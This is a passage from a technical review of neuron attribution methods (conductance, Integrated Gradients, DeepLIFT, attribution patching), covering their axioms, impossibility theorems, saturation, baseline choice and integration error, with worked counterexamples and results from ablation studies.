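3. Completeness: the scores of the layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).
4. Partition consistency: suppose one can sort the inputs and the hidden units into matching groups, so that each group of units depends only on its own group of inputs. Then the scores of each group of units must add up to the scores of its inputs.

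Their first theorem concerns path methods, which use the same integral as conductance but can follow any route from the baseline's activations to the input's. The route may depend on the lower part of the network, h, but not on g. Integrated Gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer is also a path method.

By Theorem 1, any method satisfying the first three axioms is a weighted average of path methods. The proof covers only bounded discrete domains, where each activation takes whole-number values within a fixed range and a "gradient" is the difference in the function's value between neighbouring grid points. Linearity and insensitivity imply that a unit's score is a weighted sum of these differences, with weights that do not depend on g. Completeness then implies that the weights form a flow from the baseline to the input, in which the amount entering each intermediate grid point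 equals the amount leaving it. By a standard result about network flows, any such flow can be split into flows along individual paths.

Dhamdhere and colleagues say that a proof for continuous activations would need advanced tools from functional analysis and would have little practical relevance. This is reasonable, since computers store activations with finite precision. But conductance as people compute it uses derivatives of a continuous function, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to a slightly different method.

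### Why the path should depend on the layers below

Theorem 1 allows many paths. The second theorem rules out any single path method that ignores h, if one calculates the input scores with Integrated Gradients and requires partition consistency. The proof has two steps. First, let the hidden layer simply copy the inputs. Each unit must then get the same score as the input it copies, which forces the path to be the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. The second step is an example where the straight line gives the wrong answer. Take two inputs and two hidden units:

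$$y_1 = x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad F = \sqrt{y_1}\,y_2 = x_1 x_2$$

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so the output goes from 0 to 1. At (α, α) on the input path, the gradient of F with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which averages 1/2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each input 1/2. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, and y₂ only on x₂, partition consistency requires a score of 1/2 for each unit.

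A straight line in the hidden layer passes through the points (t, t). The gradient of F with respect to y₁ is y₂/(2√y₁), which is √t/2 on this line, and the gradient with respect to y₂ is √y₁ = √t. The scores are

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\sqrt{t}}{2}\,dt = \frac{1}{3} \ \text{ for } y_1, \qquad \int_0^1 \sqrt{t}\,dt = \frac{2}{3} \ \text{ for } y_2$$

They are complete, but neither is 1/2. (The paper gives 2/3 for y₁, apparently because it leaves out the factor of 1/2 from differentiating the square root. The contradiction holds either way.)

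Conductance follows the path the activations take, (α², α). On this path, the gradient with respect to y₁ is α/(2α) = 1/2, and y₁ changes at a rate of 2α. The product is α, and its integral is 1/2. For y₂ the gradient is α and the rate is 1, which also gives 1/2.

The straight line can give a worse score than the one in this example. If y₁ is x₁ raised to the power p instead of squared, its score is 1/(p + 1). With p = 9, y₁ scores only 0.1, although the network still computes x₁x₂ and y₁ still carries all the information about x₁. Conductance is 1/2 for every p.

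The third theorem is that conductance satisfies all four axioms. The paper omits the proofs because they are easy. Partition consistency, for example, holds because the inputs in a group can affect the output only through that group's units. By the chain rule, those units therefore receive all of the group's Integrated Gradients score and none of any other group's.

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove uniqueness. Partition consistency is the only axiom that links the hidden path to the layers below, and they note that it applies only to certain networks. In most real networks the units of a layer have overlapping inputs, so the only partition puts everything in one group, and the axiom then requires no more than completeness. This happens even in the small network, which has one input. Conductance gives (1, 0) there and the straight line gives (2/3, 1/3), and neither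 pair violates any of the four axioms.

One can also easily construct a different method that satisfies all four axioms on every network, by using conductance when the layer splits into two or more groups and the straight line otherwise. Nobody would want to use this method, but excluding it requires another axiom.

Partition consistency also takes the Integrated Gradients scores of the inputs as given. Someone who distrusts those scores has no reason to want the hidden scores to match them.

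Some rival methods fail a different requirement, that a unit's score should stay the same if neither the unit nor the network's overall function changes. In an appendix, Dhamdhere and colleagues take F = y₁y₂, with y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and move the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1). DeepLIFT gives each unit 1/2. They then replace the second unit with two units that each equal √x₂, and multiply all three together. This changes neither the function nor the first unit, but DeepLIFT now gives each of the three units 1/3.

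They say that DeepLIFT satisfies all four axioms, but object that a unit's score should not fall because of a change elsewhere in the layer. Conductance meets this requirement, since the first unit keeps its score of 1/2 and the two new ones get 1/4 each. The method that follows a straight line in the hidden layer does not, because it also gives each of the three units 1/3.

### The dispute over completeness

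The two groups disagree most directly about a network with a single hidden unit. The unit computes h = −x, and the output equals h. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that internal influence gives the unit +1, whatever the path, while conductance gives it −1. They consider the positive sign highly undesirable because the unit is the only one in its layer and so must be responsible for the fall. They add that such sign errors also occur in real networks.

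Leino and colleagues reply that the objection presupposes completeness, which they see no reason to require of an influence measure. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that can be credited to a unit, from influence, how sensitive the output is to the unit. They add that even attribution measures in game theory are not always complete, and cite Straffin's analysis of two power indices, which measure how much each player counts. Only one of the indices is complete, and which one is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the inputs are. Leino and colleagues do not work out what this implies for hidden units, which usually share inputs and are rarely independent.

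Both numbers in the example are correct, but they measure different things. The +1 means that the output rises if the unit's activation rises slightly, while the −1 means that the output fell as the activation fell by 1 between the baseline and the input. For ablation, the negative sign is the useful one, because resetting the unit to 0 would raise the output.

In a layer of ReLU activations, this kind of conflict can occur only if a unit is less active on the input than on the baseline. Otherwise, multiplying the gradient at the input by the unit's change in activation cannot reverse the gradient's sign. Conductance can still have the opposite sign to the gradient at the input for other reasons, such as the gradient changing sign along the path.

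Leino and colleagues are right that completeness makes no sense for influence. Each unit's influence depends on the arbitrary scale of its activation, so adding influences is like adding a price per kilo to a price per litre. But this dependence also weakens their ranking of units by influence, because a ranking compares the same numbers. None of the five axioms prevents it, and linear agreement requires it.

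The two sets of axioms are also incompatible when P is a single input. Suppose a second network has the same hidden units as the small network but always outputs 1. At x = 1, the gradient with respect to each unit is zero in both networks. Distributional marginality therefore requires each unit to have the same influence in both, and linear agreement requires that influence to be zero in the constant network. But completeness requires the scores in the small network to sum to 1. A score that depends only on the gradients at the actual input therefore cannot account for how the output reached its value.

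Spreading P along the line from the baseline avoids the contradiction. Leino and colleagues accept that their measure needs a baseline in P for some purposes, but the points on that line are often unrealistic inputs, such as dimmed photographs, and they wanted to keep such inputs out of the scores. They similarly criticize Integrated Gradients, whose axioms do not require the path to stay close to real data.

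Completeness alone is a weak requirement, because adding the missing amount to an arbitrary unit makes any set of scores complete. It becomes a real constraint only when combined with linearity and insensitivity, and even then both (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3) satisfy all three. Completeness is a sensible requirement for reporting that a filter accounts for 20% of a class score, but it is irrelevant to choosing which units to nudge.

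### Gaps in the uniqueness claims

The 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, insensitivity and implementation invariance (the requirement that scores depend only on the function a network computes). In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found that the claim does not follow from the theorem it relies on.

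Friedman's 2004 theorem is about dividing the total cost of a service among people who each demand some amount of it. It assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost, that the cost is a smooth function of demand, and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network can violate all three assumptions, because raising an input can lower the output, ReLUs create corners in the function, and attributions can be negative.

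The gap matters because some paths double back. Friedman's theorem concerns monotone paths, along which each input moves in only one direction. Cost sharing rules out paths that double back because they can produce negative shares. Neural network attribution allows negative scores, so such a path satisfies all the axioms but is not an average of monotone ones. This makes the 2017 claim false if "path methods" means monotone paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues argue it must. They leave the claim for paths of any shape as an open conjecture. They also mention a 2021 finding by Lerma and Lucas that Integrated Gradients is not the only practical single-path method to satisfy the full list of axioms, although it is the simplest.

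The second conductance theorem cites the 2017 uniqueness result but needs only the weaker fact that two different routes give different scores for some function. With two units, the difference between the scores from two monotone routes depends on how g behaves in the area between them, and one can always choose g to make that difference nonzero.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and insensitivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They prove this for smooth functions and extend it to networks with ReLU and similar layers, as long as the paths do not run along the corners where the network is not differentiable.

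This repair does not help conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance's path through the hidden layer need not be monotone, since a unit's activation can rise and then fall as the input moves steadily. They take this as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful, but it also means that conductance can violate the new axiom.

For example, let h₁ = x, and let h₂ rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then return to 0 at x = 1. The output F = min(h₁, h₂) rises to 2/3 at x = 2/3 and then falls back to 0. It equals h₁ during the rise and h₂ during the fall, so the conductances are 2/3 for h₁ and −2/3 for h₂. The score for h₂ is negative even though raising either unit never lowers the output and h₂ has the same activation on the baseline as on the input. Non-decreasing positivity, applied to the hidden layer, would rule out this negative score.

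The axiom that restores uniqueness for inputs therefore rules out conductance for hidden units. The remaining argument for conductance is the first theorem of Dhamdhere and colleagues. They deliberately allowed paths to double back, but proved the result only on a discrete grid.

### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear scores

A score can satisfy sensible axioms without giving users the information they want. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that users of a complete and linear method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when they infer from a feature's score how the model would respond to a change in that feature. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to infer whether a higher credit score would help.

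Linearity has a narrower meaning here than before. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, are both complete and linear in this sense.

A single feature is enough to see why the result holds. Let it go from a baseline of 0 to a value of 1, and compare two models:

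$$g_1(y) = y, \qquad g_2(y) = \min(3y,\ 2 - y)$$

g₁ and g₂ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in y raises the output of g₁ and lowers that of g₂. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, because one can change the function farther from the input until the method gives that score.

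Success is measured by two rates: how often the user detects a behaviour when it is present, and how often the user rules it out when it is absent. Each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the description. A user who ignores the model and answers "yes" with some fixed probability can get any pair of rates that sum to 1. With a complete and linear method, no rule based on the scores can do better than that. The plain gradient, by contrast, perfectly detects whether the output responds to a small enough change.

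The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks is.

A worst-case result might not matter for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the curves ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, they proved that between a quarter and half of the time, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with that of the slope at x = 1. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of a feature's effect and at detecting whether it had one. Gradients and other local methods could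 do better on simple tabular data. On images every method was close to chance, so the failure there cannot be due to completeness alone.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, two methods that share these axioms may agree largely because of the axioms rather than the model, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

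### Does the theorem apply to hidden units?

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for input features, but one can treat the hidden activations as the inputs to g. The theorem then directly covers Integrated Gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer. It also covers conductance if one holds the lower part of the network fixed. Conductance is complete, and if g is a sum of separate functions of the units, each unit's conductance is the change in its own function between the baseline and the input, whatever path the activation takes. Conductance is therefore also linear in the required sense. The example above still applies if y is the only unit in a hidden layer. Its conductance is 1 in both networks, so one can't use it to infer the effect of a small increase.

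The theorem does not apply if only a weighted sum lies above the layer, because g is then linear and a unit's score is its weight times its change in activation. It also does not directly cover a ReLU unit that is inactive on the input, because a ReLU's output is never negative. Neither exception applies to units in the middle of a deep network that are active on the input and inactive on the baseline.

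Internal influence along the line also fails to distinguish the two networks, even though it is not complete and so is not covered by the theorem. If y rises steadily from 0 to 1, the gradient of g₁ is 1 throughout, while the gradient of g₂ is 3 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, which also averages 1. The version of internal influence that uses only the gradient at the input does distinguish them, with scores of 1 for g₁ and −1 for g₂.

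The same caution applies to *Matryoshka Attribution*, in which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask over a language model's internal components to find which ones to keep. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, for two reasons. The first is that the method learns an ordering, which stays the same when a constant is added to every score, so completeness does not constrain it. This is true but proves little, since subtracting the average from a set of Integrated Gradients scores would also break completeness without adding any information about the model. The second reason, which they consider more substantive, is that they train the scores directly on the task of interest. This is one of the two remedies that Bilodeau and colleagues call for. The other is to run the model repeatedly with the feature changed, which for hidden units means ablation.

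Many researchers use neuron scores to predict the effect of ablation rather than of small changes, and the theorem is less discouraging for that use. In both example networks, setting y to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output by 1, as conductance predicts, while the gradient gives the wrong prediction for g₂. Completeness guarantees this match when the layer has only one unit, but not when it has several. In the earlier small network, conductance is (1, 0), yet removing either unit alone doesn't change the output.

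The match also depends on using the same reference value for the score and the ablation. If the unit's average activation over a dataset is 0.5, ablating it to that value instead of 0 lowers the output of g₁ by 0.5 but raises that of g₂ by 0.5, although both units have a conductance of 1. A conductance measured from a black image or a zero vector therefore need not match the effect of mean ablation, even for a layer with a single unit.

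## Whether saturation and baseline problems carry over to hidden units

Neuron scores have the same problems with saturation and baseline dependence as input attribution. Taking gradients along a path fixes the simplest kind of saturation, but it adds numerical error and can give all the credit for an output to a unit that is inactive on the input.

### Two corrected examples

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two tiny networks to show how gradient times activation fails. Both examples contain a slip, and neither shows the failure as printed. The ICLR 2019 version contains the same slips.

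The first is the single-unit network from the earlier worked example, with y = 2x and a cap printed in the paper as z = max(y, 1). At the input x = 1, this formula gives z = 2, and z is still increasing with x.

When z = min(y, 1), the gradient at the input is zero, so gradient times activation is 0. Conductance is 1 because y is the only unit in its layer and the output rose by 1.

The second example is about overshooting. The network computes y = x and then max(y − 1, 0), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The paper reports a gradient times activation of 1 − ε for y, although the output is 0. But the output's gradient with respect to y is zero at this input, so the score is actually 0, which is the correct attribution.

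Gradient times activation fails just above the threshold. At x = 1 + ε, the output is ε and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1 + ε, while conductance is ε. If ε is 0.1, the scores are 1.1 and 0.1, so gradient times activation is too high by a factor of eleven. It would be correct if the output rose at the local rate all the way from zero, but the output only starts to rise at x = 1.

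Dhamdhere and colleagues add that the example can be extended so that gradient times activation has the wrong sign. This happens if the output is 2·max(y − 1, 0) − y. At y = 1.1 the output is −0.9, but the gradient is +1, so gradient times activation is +1.1.

Subtracting a reference activation does not help in any of these cases, because y is 0 on the baseline. Overshooting may matter as much as saturation in practice. A ReLU with a negative bias stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, as max(y − 1, 0) does.

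### What a path repairs

Both failures come from using the gradient at one point for the whole range between the baseline and the input. Conductance uses gradients from the whole range, so it always gives the correct total when a layer has a single unit. The mean gradient times change also gives 1 and ε here, because y changes at a constant rate.

Internal influence along the line is less robust. It gives y a score of 0.5 in the corrected saturation example. Moving the input to x = 10 leaves the output at 1 but lowers the score to 0.05, because the flat part now takes up 95% of the path.

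With several units, saturation can still cause conductance to give one of them no credit. In the small network used earlier (h₁ = 2x, h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1), F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1)), h₂ gets a conductance of 0 because it becomes active only after F has reached its maximum. Which units get credit therefore depends on the order in which they become active along the path.

A related problem arises when a later layer takes the maximum of several units, as in many convolutional networks. *IG2* (2024), a paper on input attribution, describes a straight path along which one feature is always smaller than another. The smaller feature then has a gradient of zero at every point, so Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of zero. To fix this, the paper changes both the path and the baseline.

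A hidden unit can also saturate itself. Suppose that h = min(2x, 1), k = x and F = hk, with x going from 0 to 1. Both units are 1 at the input, and setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. But h does all its moving in the first half of the path, while k is still small, so its conductance is

$$\int_0^{0.5} k\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = \int_0^{0.5} 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.25$$

and k gets the remaining 0.75. Inputs on a straight path never have this problem, because they all keep moving at a constant rate until the end.

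### The flat part of the path

Completeness guarantees that the contributions from a flat stretch of the path add up to nearly zero, but individual contributions can still be large if they cancel.

Miglani and colleagues measured these contributions for pixels by calculating Integrated Gradients for 2,500 ImageNet photographs on three image classifiers, using a zero baseline and 200 steps. They split each path where the class score had reached 90% of its total change and compared the pixel scores from the two parts.

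| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the split (0 = baseline, 1 = input) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the scores after the split, relative to those before it | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| The same ratio with the split at 99% of the change | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity between the two sets of scores | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Size here means the square root of the sum of squared pixel scores, so positive and negative scores do not cancel. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

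The saturated part after the split accounts for only 10% of the change in the output, yet its scores are about twice as large as those from the first part. Its gradients are smaller, but it is longer. The full attribution map resembles the map from the saturated part (cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.88) more than the map from the first part, where the output rises (0.63 to 0.80).

Dropping the saturated part improved the scores somewhat. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels in turn and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 without the saturated part, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the saturated part alone. Scores computed without the saturated part also changed less when they slightly perturbed the image.

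Walker et al. (2024), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, extend the idea by weighting each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point. They report better results on ImageNet than both standard Integrated Gradients and the shortened version.

All of these measurements concern inputs. They are partly relevant to conductance because a pixel's score from the saturated stretch is the sum of its conductances through the hidden units over that stretch. Large pixel scores therefore require large conductances for some pairs of pixel and unit. But a unit's conductances for different pixels can cancel, so we cannot tell from the pixel results how much of a unit's total conductance comes from the saturated stretch.

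Cutting off the flat part of the path is also riskier for hidden units than the pixel results suggest, because the output can be flat while two units are cancelling each other. Take h₁ = x, h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5) and F = h₁ − h₂, with x going from 0 to 1. The output rises to 0.5 and then stays there, because h₂ cancels any further rise in h₁. The conductances of h₁ and h₂ are 1 and −0.5. If the path is cut where the output stops rising, they become 0.5 and 0, even though setting h₂ to zero at x = 1 would double the output.

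The choice of output also affects saturation. Image classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. Miglani and colleagues show that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target class's score by S(1 − S), where S is the probability, and adds terms for the other classes. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is about 0.01. Such a small factor can shrink the contributions from the saturated stretch, but it also shrinks any score that uses only the gradient at the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the class score before the softmax in their image experiments, and Shrikumar and colleagues do so to avoid saturation.

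### Integration error

Path scores are sums over a limited number of points, and most of a deep model's gradient can lie between those points. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested this on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, with the words of the text as inputs. For 100 randomly chosen examples from each dataset, they compared the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), which it should equal.

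For the large version of BERT on news classification, more than 60 of the 100 examples came within 5% of the correct sum by 100 steps, and 98 did so by 1,000. But some examples still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps. Both results are possible because Makino and colleagues counted the first time an example came within 5%, and the error can grow again as the number of steps increases. The errors are also percentages of F(x) − F(x′), so a modest error can become a very large percentage when the difference in output is small.

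Their explanation is that the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and large only in narrow spikes, whose positions vary between examples. The error depends on whether a sampling point happens to fall inside a spike. A single hidden unit is enough to reproduce this. Let y = x, and let the output be 0 until y = 0.53, rise steadily to 1 at y = 0.58 and then stay there. The gradient is 20 on the slope and 0 elsewhere. The true conductance of y is 1, but the estimates vary:

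| Steps | Points on the slope | Estimated conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 |

Thirty steps give a worse answer than twenty. Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps separately for each example until the error is acceptable. Another option is to choose the sampling points more carefully. Singhi and Swain (2024) report in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that this can reduce computation by up to a factor of four. They too worked on input attribution.

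The error can be harder to notice for hidden units. The completeness check works for an input map but not for the neurons of one transformer block, because the residual stream bypasses them. One can check the input scores at the same points instead, but their errors might cancel in the sum even when individual neuron scores are wrong.

Arora and colleagues, citing Makino and colleagues, describe Integrated Gradients as noisy on deep models and say it takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately. The worry is reasonable, but applying it to hidden units is an extrapolation from inputs. Arora and colleagues compute their own neuron scores in 10 steps along a different path, interpolating the activation instead of the input. Makino and colleagues tested neither that path nor that number of steps.

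### Measurements on hidden components

The most direct recent evidence on hidden units is about the gradient at a single point. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) study language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on a slightly different input and measure how much the output changes. They then compare this change with the estimate from attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. This is gradient times difference from a reference, with the second input supplying the reference.

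The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant during the replacement. Zhang and Wang write the error as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where δ is the change in activation and H, the Hessian, describes how fast the gradient itself changes. The question is where this curvature comes from. One candidate is the nonlinearity of the neuron itself, which is easy to calculate. Another is everything between the neuron and the output.

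In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting it. The reliability of a neuron's gradient score therefore depends largely on the layers above it and cannot be judged from the neuron's own activation function.

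Zhang and Wang instead calculate the first term of the error directly, which takes one extra backward pass. If this term is as large as the original estimate, they treat it as a warning that the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. For large replacements, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, where they estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They were testing their own method, and on smaller models, where they could compare it with Integrated Gradients using equal compute, its advantage was modest (1.2 percentage points in the hardest setting).

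A single correction would not fix complete saturation. In the example with z = min(y, 1), the gradient and the curvature are both zero at the input, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Zhang and Wang assume the network is smooth, which rules out a sharp corner like this one, but a smooth function can be nearly as flat.

Attention provides an example. An attention head uses a softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. With two tokens, the weight of one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose that d is 10, so the weight is almost 1, and a replacement changes d to −10, which makes the weight almost 0:

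| Estimate of the change in weight | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient times change | −0.001 |
| With one curvature correction | −0.01 |
| With five corrected steps | −0.86 |
| Actual change | −1.00 |

The warning sign does work here, because the correction is ten times as large as the original estimate.

*AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention, which the paper handles by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the layers after it. The second is cancellation, which can occur when a component has large positive and negative effects through different routes. Its total gradient can then be close to zero at one point even though replacing the component has a clear effect. A longer path may help if the balance between the routes changes along it, but that isn't guaranteed.

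### Moving the baseline

In the small network with h₁ and h₂, changing only the baseline changes the conductances for the same input. With a baseline of x = 0, they are (1, 0). With a baseline of 0.5, they are (0, 0), because the output is already 1 there and nothing changes on the way to the input. With a baseline of −1, they are (3, 0), because h₁, which has no ReLU, is −2 there and so is the output.

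Averaging over the three baselines gives scores of (4/3, 0), which sum to the output at the input minus the average output on the baselines. The score for h₂ is zero with every baseline because h₂ never changes while F is below its maximum.

Gradient times activation is (0, 0) throughout. Its implicit baseline is always zero activation, which may be the wrong comparison for a unit whose activation is rarely near zero.

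### Four baselines for a hidden unit

An input feature has no natural value other than the one in the data, so its baseline has to come from outside the network. A hidden unit's baseline could plausibly be its activation on a black image, its average activation over a dataset, its activation on a related input, or zero.

These can be far apart for a unit with a large positive bias. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 2.3 on the sentence of interest, and that the gradient of the output with respect to it is always 1. Saturation then plays no part, and its score is just its activation minus its reference value:

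| Baseline | Reference value | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | 0 | 2.3 | Everything that the unit adds, including its constant part |
| Baseline input, such as zero embeddings | 2.0 | 0.3 | What the words of the sentence add to the unit's resting value |
| Mean activation over a dataset | 2.2 | 0.1 | How this sentence differs from a typical one |
| Paired sentence | 2.5 | −0.2 | How this sentence differs from one particular alternative |

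The unit could rank near the top of its layer with the first baseline and get a negative score with the last, even though the network works the same way in both cases.

Zero activation has a clear meaning in a transformer, because an MLP neuron at zero adds nothing to the output of its block. But a neuron that is always close to 2 works much like a constant, and later layers have adapted to it during training. A zero baseline gives this neuron a high score on every input. That score helps show whether the network depends on the neuron, but it does little to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

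A baseline input removes this constant part if the unit's activation on that input is its resting value. A black image may not meet this condition, because some filters may respond to darkness. Zero embeddings raise another difficulty in models such as Llama, where each block first divides a token's vector by its root mean square (plus a tiny constant). As the embedding is scaled up from zero, the normalised vector's length therefore changes mostly near the start of the path. If the embedding's mean square is 1 and the constant is 0.00001, the normalised vector reaches 95% of its final length after 1% of the path. Nearly all the change in the first block's units would then happen in that narrow region, which a small number of steps can miss. With smaller embeddings, the change is more gradual.

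**Mean activation** is the natural baseline for scores that will be tested by mean ablation. But usually no actual input produces the vector of average activations, so conductance, which must start from an input, cannot use it directly. Integrated Gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer can use it, and so can gradient times difference from a reference. For conductance, the closest option is to average the scores over many baseline inputs.

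A **paired sentence** suits the most specific questions, such as why a model predicts a plural verb after "The parents". Using "The parent" as the baseline removes everything the two sentences share. A neuron that detects that a verb should come next has the same activation in both, so a score based on the activation difference is zero, even if the model could not produce a verb without that neuron. This is the right result for that question. The method needs suitable pairs, which Arora and colleagues point out are hard to construct for ordinary text. Their experiments without pairs use zero as the baseline.

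Arora and colleagues then test the resulting circuits with mean ablation, with and without pairs. The scores therefore estimate the effect of replacing activations with one value, while the main test replaces them with another. A neuron with a constant activation of 2 could get a high score from a zero baseline, but mean ablation would not change it. They also report the unpaired results with zero ablation, which matches the baseline of those scores.

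### A unit that is off at both ends

Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to black pixels when the baseline is black. Lundstrom and colleagues note that every path method has this limitation if no input reverses direction along its path. A hidden unit's activation can reverse direction, so conductance avoids this limitation, but it has a more serious one.

None of the papers discussed here gives the following example, but it needs only two units:

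$$y = \max(0,\ 1 - |4x - 2|), \qquad u = 2\max(0,\ 4x - 2), \qquad F = \min(y + u,\ 1)$$

The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. A ReLU network can compute both units, because |4x − 2| is the sum of two ReLUs in the layer below.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, y rises from 0 to 1 and the output rises with it. After that, the output is at its maximum and the gradients are zero, so neither the fall of y nor the rise of u affects its conductance. The conductance is therefore 1 for y and 0 for u.

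But y is already zero at the input, so setting it to zero changes nothing, while setting u to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Conductance has assigned all the credit to y, which plays no part in the actual computation, and none to u, which produces the whole output.

One can defend the score because y was responsible for the rise in the output as x increased. But in an image network, y might be a unit that responds to the dim copies of a photograph on the path from the black baseline, and not to the photograph itself. Its score would then reflect how the network processes dim photographs, which few users of a neuron score want to know.

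Several other scores avoid this mistake. Integrated Gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer gives (0, 1), in agreement with ablation, because y stays at 0 while u moves from 0 to 4. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also gives (0, 1). The mean gradient times change correctly gives y a score of 0, since its total change is 0, but gives u a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, twice the change in the output. In this example, conductance is wrong because it follows the path through real activations, which was its main theoretical advantage over the straight line.

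The example shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common in trained networks. It is easy to check for, because calculating conductance already involves recording each unit's activation along the path. A unit with a large conductance but similar activations at both ends of the path is suspect, and it is probably best to ablate it before drawing any conclusion.

### Which score inherits which problem

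In the table, "overshoots" means that a score can exceed the unit's effect, as it does in the corrected second example and for u above. Overshooting does not apply to internal influence, which is a rate rather than an amount.

| Score | Can saturation hide a unit? | Overshoots? | Baseline | Integration error? | Can it credit a unit that is off at both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | Yes | Yes | Always zero activation | No | No |
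| Gradient times difference from reference | Yes | Yes | Any reference activation | No | No |
| Internal influence over real inputs | Yes, if the inputs are saturated | Does not apply | None, but one must choose the inputs | No | Yes, with a nonzero rate |
| Internal influence on the line | Partly: long flat stretches shrink the score | Does not apply | An input | Yes | Yes, with a nonzero rate |
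| Mean gradient times change | Less often | Yes, if the unit moves unevenly | An input | Yes | No |
| Conductance | Yes, if the unit becomes active late | Not in a layer with one unit | An input | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients on a straight line in the layer | Less often | Not in a layer with one unit | Any set of activations | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Less often | Not in a layer with one unit | A reference input | No | No |
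| Integrated Gradients on one unit at a time | Yes, if other units keep the output at its maximum | No, it equals ablation | Any reference activation | Yes | No |

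## How well the scores predict the effect of removing a unit

The examples so far show how each score can fail, but not how often it fails in a trained network. One way to find out is to remove units from such a network, measure how much the output changes, and compare the changes with the scores.

### Removing filters one at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this prediction in the first version of their conductance paper, from May 2018. For each of 100 images from the ImageNet validation set, they found the ten filters in Inception with the highest conductance. They switched these filters off one at a time by setting the filter's bias to minus infinity, which makes its output zero at every position. They then measured the drop in the predicted class's score before the softmax. They repeated the process with the other attribution scores.

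The same paper reports a similar study of a network that classifies the sentiment of short texts. The network has 256 filters, and the study used 100 inputs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of removing a filter.

| Score | Inception | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
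| Internal influence on the line | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation was almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a unit, as expected, because it ignores the layers above. Gradient times activation predicted this effect better than conductance did on both networks, although Dhamdhere and colleagues had criticised it for saturation and overshooting.

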